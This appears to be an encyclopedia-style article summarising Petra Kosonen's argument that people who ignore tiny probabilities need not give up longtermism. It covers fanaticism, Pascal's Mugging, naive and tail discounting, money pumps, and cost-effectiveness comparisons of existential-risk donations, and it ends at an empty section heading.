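# Petra Kosonen on ignoring tiny probabilities and the value of the far future

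## Longtermism, fanaticism and the proposal to ignore tiny probabilities

Longtermism is the view that, in the most important decisions, the expected effect of our acts on the value of the world depends mainly on their possible consequences in the far future. Its defenders argue that so many people may live in later centuries that even a very small chance of affecting how those centuries go can outweigh everything an act does for people alive today. Critics object to letting tiny chances of huge payoffs determine what we do, and some philosophers hold that we should ignore such chances altogether.

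Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that people who ignore tiny probabilities should not give up longtermism. Petra Kosonen, a philosopher, was at the Population Wellbeing Initiative of the University of Texas at Austin when the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, issued the paper. An earlier version is the sixth chapter of Kosonen's Oxford thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022).

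### Expected utility and the case for longtermism

A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. To get the expected utility of a prospect X, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o in the prospect, and u(o) is the utility of o, a measure of how good o is compared with the alternatives. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high.

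Maximising expected value seems sensible for ordinary risks. In a later essay, *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen compares a charity that saves one person for certain with one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. The risky charity saves ten people in expectation, so it is the better choice. But the same calculation favours a charity with a probability of 10^-26 of saving 10^27 people, and a donor who picks that one will almost certainly save nobody, when they could have saved one person for certain.

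The case for longtermism has the same form. Kosonen concentrates on existential risks, which are risks of destroying humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two of longtermism's main defenders, give 10^14 future lives as one of their more conservative estimates. On that estimate, lowering the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10^-8) is worth as much as saving a million lives. On their main estimate of 10^24 future lives, it is worth as much as saving 10^16 lives. Nick Bostrom had argued along these lines in 2003. Russell (2023) reports in *On two arguments for fanaticism* that, by Bostrom's most conservative estimate, reducing existential risk by one part in 10^24 would be better than directly saving a hundred thousand people. Russell finds this troubling because anyone who made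 that trade would almost certainly have sacrificed a hundred thousand lives and achieved nothing.

Greaves and MacAskill deny that longtermists need to go so far. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on an effective altruism forum, relays their comparison with seat belts and bicycle helmets. The chance of dying is about one in a million for every 35 miles cycled or 500 miles driven, and nobody thinks it fanatical to guard against that risk. If we can affect the far future with probabilities well above one in a million, then acting on them is no stranger than wearing a seat belt. The comparison works for probabilities of that size, but it doesn't support acting on Bostrom's 10^-24. It also doesn't show how large a difference any one person can make, and Kosonen grants that a single individual is very unlikely to affect whether an existential catastrophe occurs.

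### Pascal's Mugging

The best-known case against following expected utility into very small probabilities is Pascal's Mugging, a dialogue that Bostrom published in 2009, drawing on informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. A stranger tells Pascal that he is an Operator from the Seventh Dimension and that, in return for ten livres, he will use magic to give Pascal an extra thousand quadrillion (10^18) happy days. Pascal is nearly certain that the stranger is lying. But if he gives the story a probability of one in 10^16, the offer is worth a hundred happy days in expectation, which is worth more to him than ten livres. If his probability is lower, the mugger can promise more, and some promise will be large enough as long as the probability is above zero and there is no limit on utility.

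Peter Baumann has argued that the probability Pascal gives to the mugger keeping his promise should fall faster than the promised payoff rises, in which case raising the offer does not help the mugger. Robin Hanson has suggested a reason why the probability should fall in this way: in a world with a vast number of people, they cannot all control one another's existence, so each should doubt that he is the one who does. Kosonen answers that in the version above the payoff is a longer life for Pascal himself, and great influence over one's own future is less surprising than great influence over the fate of countless strangers. This answers Hanson's argument, but it is less clear that it answers Baumann's, which does not depend on who receives the happy days.

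A second version brings the problem closer to longtermism. In a 2021 paper by Dylan Balfour, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secretive organisation is preparing a disease that will make Earth uninhabitable within two years. He says that the brewery that makes one of the pub's ales also develops vaccines, but will lose its electricity unless it gets another £2 towards its bill. The stranger has left his wallet at home, but Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint. With the whole human future at stake, even a minute probability that the story is true seems to justify the price. An obvious objection is that £2 would do more good at an organisation that works on existential risk. Kosonen accepts this, but notes that if Pascal knows he will not donate the money, the pint may still be his better option. Balfour's mugger also warns that an expected utility maximiser would have to ask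 of every action which alternative is least likely to doom humanity.

Why not give these stories a probability of exactly zero? The difficulty is that zero probabilities are permanent for a Bayesian, that is, for someone who responds to new evidence E by replacing the probability of a hypothesis H with its probability given E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If P(H) is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence. Yet if the mugger took Pascal to the Seventh Dimension, Pascal should at least find the original offer more credible than before, even though he might reasonably conclude that he was hallucinating. After repeated visits, he should certainly not consider the offer impossible. Outlandish claims should therefore get tiny probabilities above zero, which is all the mugger needs.

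### Fanaticism and the arguments for it

What the mugger exploits is a general feature of the theory, which philosophers call fanaticism:

> For any probability p > 0 and any finite utility u, there is a finite utility U large enough that getting U with probability p (and otherwise nothing) is better than getting u for certain.

If utilities are unbounded, expected utility theory implies fanaticism, because a probability p of any utility U greater than u/p, and zero otherwise, has higher expected utility than u for certain. Fanaticism concerns only finite payoffs, so banning infinite payoffs, such as those in Pascal's wager about God, does not avoid it. In the negative counterpart of fanaticism, a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome is worse than any given bad outcome that is certain.

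Most people find fanaticism very hard to believe when they first encounter it. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) replies that intuitions about small probabilities are a poor guide. For example, mock jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. More importantly, some arguments for fanaticism do not assume expected utility theory.

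The main argument begins with a story from Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). You are about to die, but you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. You accept. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, and you keep accepting trades that each multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After ten trades, the ticket is for ten billion years and still works with a probability of just over 0.99. After 50,000 trades, it is for 10^50,000 years but works with a probability below 1 in 10^21, and you die that night.

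Each trade looked like an improvement, but together they exchanged a sure good for practically nothing. Two premises produce this result. The first, which Kosonen calls Anti-Timidity, is that a large enough increase in the payoff can always compensate for a tiny decrease in its probability. The second is transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Anti-Timidity implies that each ticket is better than the one before it, so by transitivity the last ticket is better than the one you started with.

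Beckstead and Thomas generalise this into a trilemma. They show that every theory of the value of prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a timid theory, however strictly one defines a "slight" loss of probability, there is some point at which no increase in the payoff makes up for one. A non-transitive theory can count each trade as an improvement without counting the last prospect as better than the first. The proof follows the devil's procedure. If a theory is not timid, one can move from any sure payoff to a better prospect with a slightly lower probability, and a finite number of such steps can reach any positive probability, however small. Transitivity then implies recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas endorse none of the three options, and regard timidity and recklessness as implausible for many kinds of goods.

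A separate argument appeals to events we cannot alter, such as those in ancient Egypt or a distant galaxy. It seems that these events should not affect which of our options is better. Wilkinson shows that anyone who denies fanaticism must let them affect this, and calls the problem a version of the Egyptology objection, after an older complaint in population ethics. Kosonen's thesis gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose that Safe creates one happy life for certain, while Risky creates n + 1 happy lives with a tiny probability p and otherwise none. Meanwhile, a distant planet faces its own gamble, involving a probability q slightly smaller than p. The total number of happy lives is then as follows.

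| Probability | p | q | q | … | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant planet alone | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | n |
| Safe plus distant planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | n + 1 |
| Risky plus distant planet | n + 1 | 1 | 2 | … | n |

Both combined prospects can produce any total from 1 to n + 1. They differ only in that Safe gives the extra probability, p − q, to the worst total and Risky gives it to the best. So Risky with the planet is better than Safe with the planet by stochastic dominance, the principle that a prospect is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. According to separability, the distant planet is irrelevant to the ranking, so Risky is also better than Safe on its own. This is fanaticism, because p can be as small as one likes. For p to be one in a million, n need only be a million.

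### Russell's reply

Stochastic dominance is about as secure as any principle in decision theory, so Russell turns to separability. Russell shows that full separability contradicts stochastic dominance, assuming that only the number of happy lives matters.

The proof uses the St Petersburg game, in which somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. Let lottery W create 2^n happy lives if the first heads comes on toss n, and let X and Y be lotteries with the same probabilities but one life fewer in each outcome. By dominance, W is better than X and better than Y. By separability, a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there. But X and Y can be set up so that this is false, using one extra coin toss. If the extra coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice what W does, minus one. If it lands tails, they swap roles. X and Y each still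 have the right probabilities (a half for one life, a quarter for three, an eighth for seven, and so on). But together they always create exactly twice as many lives as W, as do two copies of W. Dominance and separability therefore imply that the pair of W lotteries is better than a pair that creates the same number of lives in every state.

This does not refute every argument from separability. The argument in the table above needs separability only for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, and that restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance. Russell doubts that anything supports the restricted version without equally supporting the full one, but leaves the question open. Wilkinson has since defended a different version, restricted to distant prospects that are probabilistically independent of our own. It also leads to fanaticism, and Russell's correlated lotteries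 do not apply to it.

Fanaticism also has an awkward consequence in St Petersburg cases. Adding one life to every outcome of W produces a lottery that is plainly better than W. But a fanatic values the unplayed W above any finite number of lives, so whatever the improved lottery yields, the fanatic will want to swap the result for a fresh W, and would accept a loss to do so. Kosonen concludes in the thesis that the debate is inconclusive, and Russell also professes not to know whether fanaticism is true.

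### Bounding utility, or ignoring small probabilities

One way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on utility, so that no payoff is large enough to make up for an arbitrarily small probability. This is the orthodox position in decision theory, whose standard axioms require bounded utilities. Kosonen rejects it for moral decisions. Suppose that saving some very large number of lives achieves 99.9% of the maximum utility. Then saving that many for certain is better than a 99.8% chance of saving any greater number, even a trillion times as many. Close to the ceiling, extra lives count for so little that trivial harms can outweigh them. For example, one coin toss might yield many happy lives on heads and one headache on tails, while another yields vastly more happy lives on heads and two headaches on tails. With bounded utilities, the first can be better because it risks one fewer headache.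 A very high ceiling also doesn't help much with the mugger.

Kosonen examines the alternative of keeping utilities as they are and treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero when deciding. This is called probability discounting, and it is distinct from giving future welfare less weight because it is in the future. The idea is as old as the St Petersburg game, whose original version Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1713. He observed that the game's expected payout is infinite, although no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play, and concluded that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". His cousin Daniel argued instead that each additional coin is worth less to the player than the one before, but that solution fails if the prize is something whose value does not diminish in this way, as may be true of days of life. Buffon and Condorcet later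 took up Nicolaus's idea. More recently, Nicholas Smith has argued that ignoring small probabilities is rationally permissible, and Bradley Monton has argued that one ought to do it, with a cut-off far below those proposed in the eighteenth century.

If Pascal follows Monton, he can keep his ten livres. His probability of one in 10^16 is below Monton's cut-off of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, so he treats it as zero, however large the promised reward. The same rule may also undermine longtermism, and Kosonen considers three arguments that it does. According to the Low Risks Argument, existential catastrophes are so improbable that we should act as though they will not happen. The Small Future Argument is that once we ignore unlikely scenarios such as space settlement and digital minds, the expected number of future people is too small for longtermism to be true. According to the No Difference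 Argument, the probability that any given agent's actions determine whether a catastrophe occurs is so small that the agent should ignore it.

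## Which probabilities are ignored, and whether extinction is among them

Proposals to ignore small probabilities differ enormously on how small they must be. Buffon's threshold was 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the probability that a 56-year-old man dies within a day. Reasonable people usually ignore that possibility, so Buffon thought they could ignore anything less likely. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, because nobody worries about that difference. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, or one 200-billionth of Buffon's. It is close to the probability that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row, which Monton treats as something that will not happen.

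Monton does not expect everyone to adopt this number. He thinks people may choose their own threshold within reason, though 1/2 would be irrational and an astronomically small threshold would be unreasonable. Kosonen agrees that rationality does not require any particular threshold, but adds that a subjective one suits personal choices better than ethics. If two people disagree about which of two policies is better for the world, it would be odd if both were right because they had picked different thresholds. Nicholas Smith lets the threshold vary from one decision to the next. When a prospect has finitely many possible outcomes, he allows a threshold lower than all their probabilities, which means ignoring none of them.

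Critics object that any choice of threshold is arbitrary. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, a post by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, separates two complaints. One is that there is no reason to pick one number over another close to it. The other is that a principle of rational choice should not stop applying below some probability. Suppose you can fire one of two equally expensive missiles at an approaching asteroid. You would choose a 50% chance of success over 49%, and a chance of 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 200,000. But if your threshold is 1 in 100 million, you have no reason to prefer a chance of 1 in a billion to 1 in 2 billion, because you treat both as zero.

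Kosonen mentions that the threshold might instead be vague, citing Lundgren and Stefánsson, two critics of ignoring small risks. A vague threshold would avoid a sharp cutoff, but it would not explain why the threshold should lie near 1 in 10,000 rather than a million times lower.

### Naive discounting

The simplest rule, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, applies the threshold to each outcome separately. One supposes that some outcome with a probability of at least t will occur, where t is the threshold, and then maximises expected utility as usual. In symbols, the probability-discounted expected utility of a prospect X is

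EU_pd(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o) / Σ p(o),

where both sums include only the outcomes with p(o) ≥ t. The division makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. X is at least as good as Y exactly when EU_pd(X) is at least as high as EU_pd(Y).

Whether the probability of extinction is small enough to ignore depends on how finely outcomes are divided. Suppose the risk of human extinction over the next century is 10%. As a single outcome, "extinction this century" has a probability far above every threshold mentioned so far. But one can divide it by the hour, as Kosonen does with an asteroid that strikes between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. A century has about 876,600 hours, so if the 10% is spread evenly, extinction in any given hour has a probability of roughly 1 in 9 million. That is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. It is still above Monton's, but one can divide the hours further,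 or distinguish extinctions by cause and place, until every possibility is small enough to ignore.

Kosonen considers a principled way to distinguish outcomes, which counts two as different only if one is better than the other. This stops us from multiplying outcomes by adding irrelevant detail, but it doesn't help with extinction. If humanity dies out a day later, people get one more day of life, so that extinction differs slightly in value and counts as a separate outcome. Each such outcome could be improbable enough to ignore, however likely extinction was overall. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls it "mad" to ignore a high total risk on these grounds. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, finds that rules that ignore improbable states of the world also depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

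Naive discounting also conflicts with statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every state and better in some possible state. Suppose one act has a probability below the threshold of saving a life and otherwise changes nothing, while another act certainly saves nobody. Naive discounting ranks them as equal, although the first might save someone and cannot do harm.

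Bringing back the ignored outcomes as tie-breakers fixes the case of the single life, but Kosonen shows that it fails in others. Suppose a computer picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, and the threshold is 0.03. Prospect A pays $10 on the numbers 1 to 50 and $100 on 51. Prospect B is the same except that it also pays $100 on 50, so it is plainly better. But the $100 prize has a probability of 0.01 in A and 0.02 in B, so the rule ignores it in both. A then has a discounted value of 0.50 × 10 / 0.99, or about $5.05, and B has 0.49 × 10 / 0.98, or $5. Since these values aren't tied, the tie-breaker doesn't apply, and the rule ranks A above B.

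### Tail discounting

Kosonen considers tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas also discuss, more plausible. To apply it, we order a prospect's possible outcomes from worst to best and remove a total probability of t from each end. If an outcome straddles the cut, we remove only part of its probability. We then rescale the remaining probabilities and calculate the expected utility. If two prospects are equal on this measure, the one with the higher ordinary expected utility is better.

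Kosonen calls an outcome normal if there is a non-negligible probability of getting something at least as good and a non-negligible probability of getting something at most as good. Only outcomes that fail one of these conditions are ignored entirely, so an outcome in the middle of the ordering from worst to best counts even if its own probability is tiny.

This removes the difficulty about hours and days. Dividing extinction into a million slightly different extinctions does not change the order of the outcomes or how much probability lies on either side of them. The tie-breaker favors the act with a tiny chance of saving a life, since its ordinary expected utility is higher than that of doing nothing. Tail discounting also ranks the computer lotteries correctly. Removing 0.03 of the probability from each end leaves both A and B with a 0.48 chance of $10 out of the remaining 0.94, so their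 discounted values are equal at about $5.11. Their ordinary expected values are $6 and $6.90, so the tie-breaker ranks B higher.

Tail discounting usually lets Pascal keep his money, because the mugger's reward is at the extreme end of what might happen to him. But suppose Pascal thinks he has a non-negligible chance of going to heaven, which would be at least as good as what the mugger promises. Then the mugger's reward is no longer in the tail, because tail discounting depends on the probability of doing at least that well by any route, however unlikely the mugger's story is. The rule may therefore require Pascal to pay.

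### Paying for what one already has

Another problem with tail discounting is that it violates Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. According to this axiom, if A is better than B, then getting A with probability p and C otherwise is better than getting B with probability p and C otherwise. Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that people who discount small probabilities violate this axiom and are therefore vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to them, that leaves them with a sure loss.

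The thesis gives an example in dollars. Let the threshold be 0.01, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. Prospect A gives you nothing for certain. Prospect B gives you an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1,000,000. You prefer A, as anyone would. Now mix each prospect with a 98% chance of simply getting $1:

| Probability | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mixed with $1 | $0 | $0 | $1 |
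| B mixed with $1 | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 |

In the B mixture, the million-dollar loss has a probability of exactly 0.01, so it falls entirely within the lower tail, leaving $1 for certain. In the A mixture, cutting the lower tail removes only half of the chance of getting nothing, and the discounted value is 0.97 / 0.98, or just under $0.99. So you prefer the B mixture, although you prefer A to B. This is true however large the loss is.

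Suppose you own the B mixture, and a trader offers to swap it for an identical mixture that pays one cent less in every case. If you refuse, a random draw decides whether you get $1 outright (98%) or are left with B (2%). If you are left with B, the trader will let you exchange it for A. You know you would accept, because B carries an even chance of losing a million dollars and A doesn't. Refusing the first trade therefore amounts to choosing the A mixture, which you value at about $0.9898. You value the trader's reduced B mixture at $0.99, so you accept the first trade. But you could have refused both trades and kept the original B mixture, which pays one cent more than the reduced one whatever happens.

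You could escape by deciding in advance to refuse both trades and sticking to that, which philosophers call resolute choice. Kosonen finds it untenable here, because if the draw leaves you with B, you would have to keep an even chance of losing a million dollars when you could have walked away with nothing. The loss could be arbitrarily large. Even without a trader, someone who follows the rule would want to bind themselves beforehand to the risk of this ruinous gamble, which seems to me worse than losing the cent.

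There is also a money pump against Continuity, another of the axioms. It works because people who discount tiny probabilities will pay a fixed sum to raise a probability from just below the threshold to just above it, however small the increase. Kosonen considers this less serious, because the buyer at least gets something for the money. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, likewise claims to have compelling arguments of this kind for Independence but not for Continuity. People who maximise expected utility are also open to money pumps if their utilities are unbounded, though those pumps exploit infinitely many possibilities.

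Cibinel (2023) raises a different objection in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*. Any precise procedure for deciding what to ignore, including tail discounting, either leads to verdicts as fanatical as the ones it was meant to prevent or produces cyclic preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Letting the threshold vary with context does not help. Kosonen does not need to answer these objections to defend longtermism, because they count against probability discounting itself. If they succeed, discounting is no reason to give up longtermism.

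### Weak evidence and abnormal events

Some philosophers would decide which probabilities to ignore on grounds other than their size. Rethink Priorities distinguishes small chances that we know from small credences that reflect our ignorance of how the world works. We know exactly how unlikely a fair coin is to land tails thirty times in a row, but nobody has a comparable model of muggers from the Seventh Dimension. When our evidence is too coarse to distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion, Rethink Priorities argues that we sometimes have good reason to round down to zero. The threshold then depends on the quality of the evidence, which makes it less arbitrary. The principles of rational choice do not change at the threshold, but we lose the ability to apply them.

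This approach can separate extinction risks that a numerical threshold would treat alike. Astronomers have searched the sky for large asteroids, and they estimate a 1 in 150 million chance that one at least ten kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. This estimate rests on observation, so one cannot dismiss it merely because it is small. The probability that a particular donation prevents an AI catastrophe is a subjective credence about how the world works, and Rethink Priorities gives efforts to avert an AI apocalypse as an example of this kind of uncertainty. Being subjective doesn't show that the credence is low or that we should round it down, but someone who wants to set it aside has to argue about the evidence, not just point to a number.

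The epistemologist Martin Smith decides which risks are negligible without using probabilities. On his account, a risk is negligible if the event would be sufficiently abnormal given our evidence, meaning that it would call for special explanation. A particular ticket's winning a fair lottery is very improbable, but it needs no special explanation, because some ticket had to win. Dividing the century into shorter periods makes no difference to whether the risk of extinction is negligible, since extinction at some time in the century is only as abnormal as the least abnormal way it could happen. Whether we can ignore that risk therefore depends on whether a catastrophe would be abnormal given what we know about pathogens or AI, which a low probability would not settle.

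### The Low Risks Argument

According to the Low Risks Argument, existential catastrophes are too improbable to take into account. The argument needs a time limit, since humanity will almost certainly die out eventually. Kosonen considers the next hundred years and finds that even over this period the probabilities seem too high to ignore.

The main figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the total risk of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6. His estimates for particular causes include 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. The astronomer Martin Rees was more pessimistic in 2003, giving our present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. Kosonen also cites lower estimates, some of them for extinction alone. Greaves and MacAskill suggest at least 1 in 1,000 for an AI catastrophe as bad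 as extinction or worse. They regard this as very conservative because the median expert in a survey published in 2018 gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie give a range for extinction-level pandemics. For asteroids, Kosonen multiplies the 1 in 150 million chance of a collision by a 1% chance that it would kill everyone.

| Risk over 100 years | Estimate | Against 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | Against 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) |
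|---|---|---|---|
| All existential risks (Ord) | 1 in 6 | Above | Above |
| AI (Ord) | 1 in 10 | Above | Above |
| AI (Greaves and MacAskill) | At least 1 in 1,000 | Above | Above |
| Engineered pandemics (Ord) | 1 in 30 | Above | Above |
| Extinction-level pandemic (Millett and Snyder-Beattie) | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50 | Depends on the estimate | Above |
| Asteroids and comets (Ord) | 1 in 1,000,000 | Below | Above |
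| Extinction from a large asteroid | 1 in 15 billion | Below | Above |

These estimates date from between 2003 and 2021, and they are judgements more than measurements. Kosonen notes that people have questioned the higher ones, partly because humanity might well recover from a catastrophe that did not kill everyone. But the argument against ignoring the total holds even if the estimates are inaccurate, because Ord's 1 in 6 would have to be more than 1,600 times too high to fall below Buffon's threshold. Conclusions about the individual rows are less secure, because they depend on how outcomes are divided up. A naive discounter who uses Buffon's threshold ignores "extinction by asteroid", but if the outcome is "extinction from any cause", the risk from asteroids is included in a total that is above the threshold.

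High estimates also create a problem for longtermists. *High risk, low reward*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, argues that, across a range of assumptions, the more dangerous we think our situation is, the less valuable it becomes to reduce existential risk. To see why this might be so, suppose every century carried a risk of 1 in 6. Humanity could then expect to survive only five more centuries on average, so preventing a catastrophe now would preserve only a short future. A longtermist who relies on Ord's figure to answer the Low Risks Argument therefore needs a reason to expect the risk to fall later.

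### Extinction in the middle of the distribution

Kosonen's other reply does not depend on high estimates. Under tail discounting, one ignores only the best and worst ends of the distribution, and extinction need not be at either end. Kosonen argues that the future has a non-negligible probability of being better than extinction, for example because technology makes lives go well, and a non-negligible probability of being worse. The suffering of people and animals may already outweigh everything good in the world, and this may continue.

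Suppose, for example, that the threshold is Buffon's 1 in 10,000 and the probability of near-term extinction is one in a million. Naive discounting ignores this probability. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of a future worse than extinction. The probability of an outcome at least as bad as extinction is then 5.0001%, and the probability of an outcome at least as good is about 95%. Both are far above the threshold, so extinction is a normal outcome and its whole one-in-a-million probability counts. An act that lowers this probability even slightly shifts some of it to better futures, most of which also count. The act can therefore be worth doing, however small the reduction, if enough is at stake.

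If no possible future is worse than extinction, tail discounting ignores extinction just as naive discounting does, because the one-in-a-million chance of an outcome at least that bad lies entirely within the lower tail. The reply therefore works only if there is at least a small chance of a worse future. In this example, extinction begins to count once that chance exceeds 99 in a million, and it counts fully at 100 in a million. Few people who have thought about war, tyranny or factory farming could be confident that the chance is lower than that. But anyone who thinks that a future with people in it is always better than extinction cannot use this reply and has to rely on the estimates instead.

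The dependence on worse futures is also strange in itself. If we made the world safe from every fate worse than extinction, we would ignore a small risk of extinction, although we would have more to lose. And extinction counts for the same reason that a believer in heaven may have to pay the mugger, namely that other possibilities push an improbable outcome out of the tail. Kosonen anticipates the complaint that tail discounting therefore fails to capture what made ignoring small probabilities attractive.

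A variant called baseline tail discounting captures it better. One compares each option with a baseline, such as doing nothing, and works out how much better or worse things would go in each state of the world. One then orders these differences from the largest loss to the largest gain and cuts off both ends. An act that halves a one-in-a-million risk of extinction makes an enormous difference, but only with a probability of one in two million, so one ignores that gain under Buffon's threshold. One would ignore it even if the risk were 1 in 6, as long as the act's chance of preventing the catastrophe were small enough. Kosonen concedes that this variant ignores such gains, but responds with an argument about what many agents can achieve together.

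## Whether enough future remains once unlikely scenarios are ignored

Even if extinction is too likely to ignore, preventing it might not be worth enough to make longtermism true. That depends on how many people would live if humanity survived, and the largest estimates rely on scenarios that may never happen. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10^14 future lives assumes that humanity stays on Earth. Thorstad (2023) reports in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that their estimate rises to 10^27 if humanity settles the solar system and to 10^36 if it settles the Milky Way. Digital minds could make the future population even larger. The Small Future Argument is that longtermism fails if we ignore these unlikely scenarios.

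Kosonen thinks it is overconfident to be nearly certain that neither space settlement nor digital minds will happen, since we know of no reason why they would be physically impossible. Something physically possible can still be very improbable, but to ignore both under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, we would have to be more than 99.99% sure that neither will happen. Kosonen's main reply is that longtermism doesn't need either, because enough people may live on Earth.

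### What Shivani can do with $10,000

Kosonen adapts an example from Greaves and MacAskill in which Shivani has $10,000 to give away. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes insecticide-treated bednets and saves a life for a little over $4,000, so her money would save about 2.5 lives there. Kosonen supposes that longtermism is true in Shivani's situation if and only if giving the money to reduce existential risk would add more than 2.5 lives to the far future, meaning the time from a hundred years from now onward.

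This test counts an added future life as equal to a life saved. Someone who thinks saving existing people matters more than creating new ones would require more future lives, or reject the comparison. But the test also leaves out people alive today who would otherwise die in the catastrophe, so it understates the value of preventing it.

For asteroids, Kosonen uses a 1 in 15 billion risk of extinction this century. Finding almost all the remaining large asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion, and Kosonen assumes that finding one on a collision course would cut the risk of extinction by 5%. Shivani's gift is 1/120,000 of the cost, so it removes 1 part in 2.4 million of the risk. Multiplying this by 1 in 15 billion gives a reduction in extinction risk of about 3 × 10^-17, or 1 in 33,000 trillion. This is so small partly because astronomers have already done the most valuable work. NASA's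 Spaceguard Survey, which tracks near-Earth objects, reduced extinction risk by at least 1 in 2,000 trillion for every $100 spent, over 1,600 times as much per dollar as Shivani's gift would.

For pandemics, Kosonen uses a risk of 1 in 22,000, from the lower part of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range. They estimate that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would reduce this risk by at least 1%. Shivani's share of that sum would reduce it by 1 part in 2.5 billion, an absolute reduction of about 1 in 50 trillion.

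The AI estimate uses a risk of 1 in 1,000 and assumes, again following Greaves and MacAskill, that $1 billion spent on AI safety would remove at least 1% of it. Shivani's $10,000 would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, 5,000 times the reduction she can get from pandemic prevention. The 1% is the weakest input, because nobody can observe how much a given sum reduces the risk.

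Dividing 2.5 by each reduction gives the number of future lives needed to match the nets. Kosonen converts this into a lifespan for humanity by assuming a constant population of 11 billion people who each live 80 years.

| Donation | Reduction in risk this century | Future lives needed | Expected lifespan needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |
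| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |

A population of 11 billion takes about 182 years to produce 25 billion lives, and these years must come after the first hundred. Kosonen allows for the chance that humanity dies out before then and finds that an expected lifespan for humanity of 265 years is enough, which corresponds to a constant extinction risk of 0.38% a year. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century is about 0.18% a year, so AI safety passes even on that pessimistic figure. These calculations come from the 2022 thesis, and a forum *Summary* of the 2023 paper gives the same results.

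Kosonen also considers much longer futures. Natural extinction risks alone suggest that humanity has at least 87,000 years left, which would mean 12 trillion more people. That is enough for AI safety to pass, but not pandemic prevention. Pandemic prevention passes if humanity lasts a million years, roughly as long as the average hominin species. Asteroid detection passes only if humanity survives for most of the billion years that the Earth will remain habitable.

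The longer figures leave out the man-made dangers that Shivani is trying to reduce. If the risk is constant, an expected lifespan of 900,000 years requires a total risk of about 1 in 9,000 per century. But the AI risk in Kosonen's calculation is 1 in 1,000 for this century. Pandemic prevention can therefore do more good than the nets only if the danger from AI mostly passes.

### If the risk stays at 1 in 6

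Kosonen does not calculate how many lives the AI donation would add at Ord's level of risk, but the same inputs give the answer. At a constant yearly risk of 0.18%, a humanity that survives this century can expect about 1/0.0018, or 555, more years. (The five centuries given earlier for the same risk count only centuries that humanity completes.) With 11 billion people alive at any time, each living 80 years, about 76 billion people would live in that period. Reducing the probability of extinction by 1 in 10 billion would then add an expected 7.6 lives, compared with 2.5 from the nets.

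AI safety is therefore three times as good as the nets, a small margin given how uncertain the inputs are. Kosonen assumes that $1 billion would remove 1% of the AI risk. If it removed less than about 0.33%, the nets would be better. Assuming the same future, pandemic prevention adds about 0.0015 lives and asteroid detection about two millionths of a life, both far fewer than the nets.

Ignoring small probabilities barely affects this calculation. At 0.18% a year, the probability of surviving more than about 5,100 years is 1 in 10,000, so Buffon's threshold removes only futures longer than that, which lowers the expected lifespan by less than a year. The value of the AI donation does not depend on an improbably long future, so the Small Future Argument fails against it if Kosonen's inputs are roughly right.

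The threshold matters much more if there is some chance that humanity becomes permanently safe. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion safe years would add a million years to humanity's expected lifespan. Tail discounting with Buffon's threshold would remove a tenth of that chance, leaving about 900,000 years. The AI donation would then add roughly 12,000 lives, and pandemic prevention would match the nets. A one-in-a-million chance of the same future would ordinarily add a thousand expected years, but Buffon's threshold removes it entirely. It would still count under Monton's far lower threshold.

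### Thorstad's objection and the time of perils

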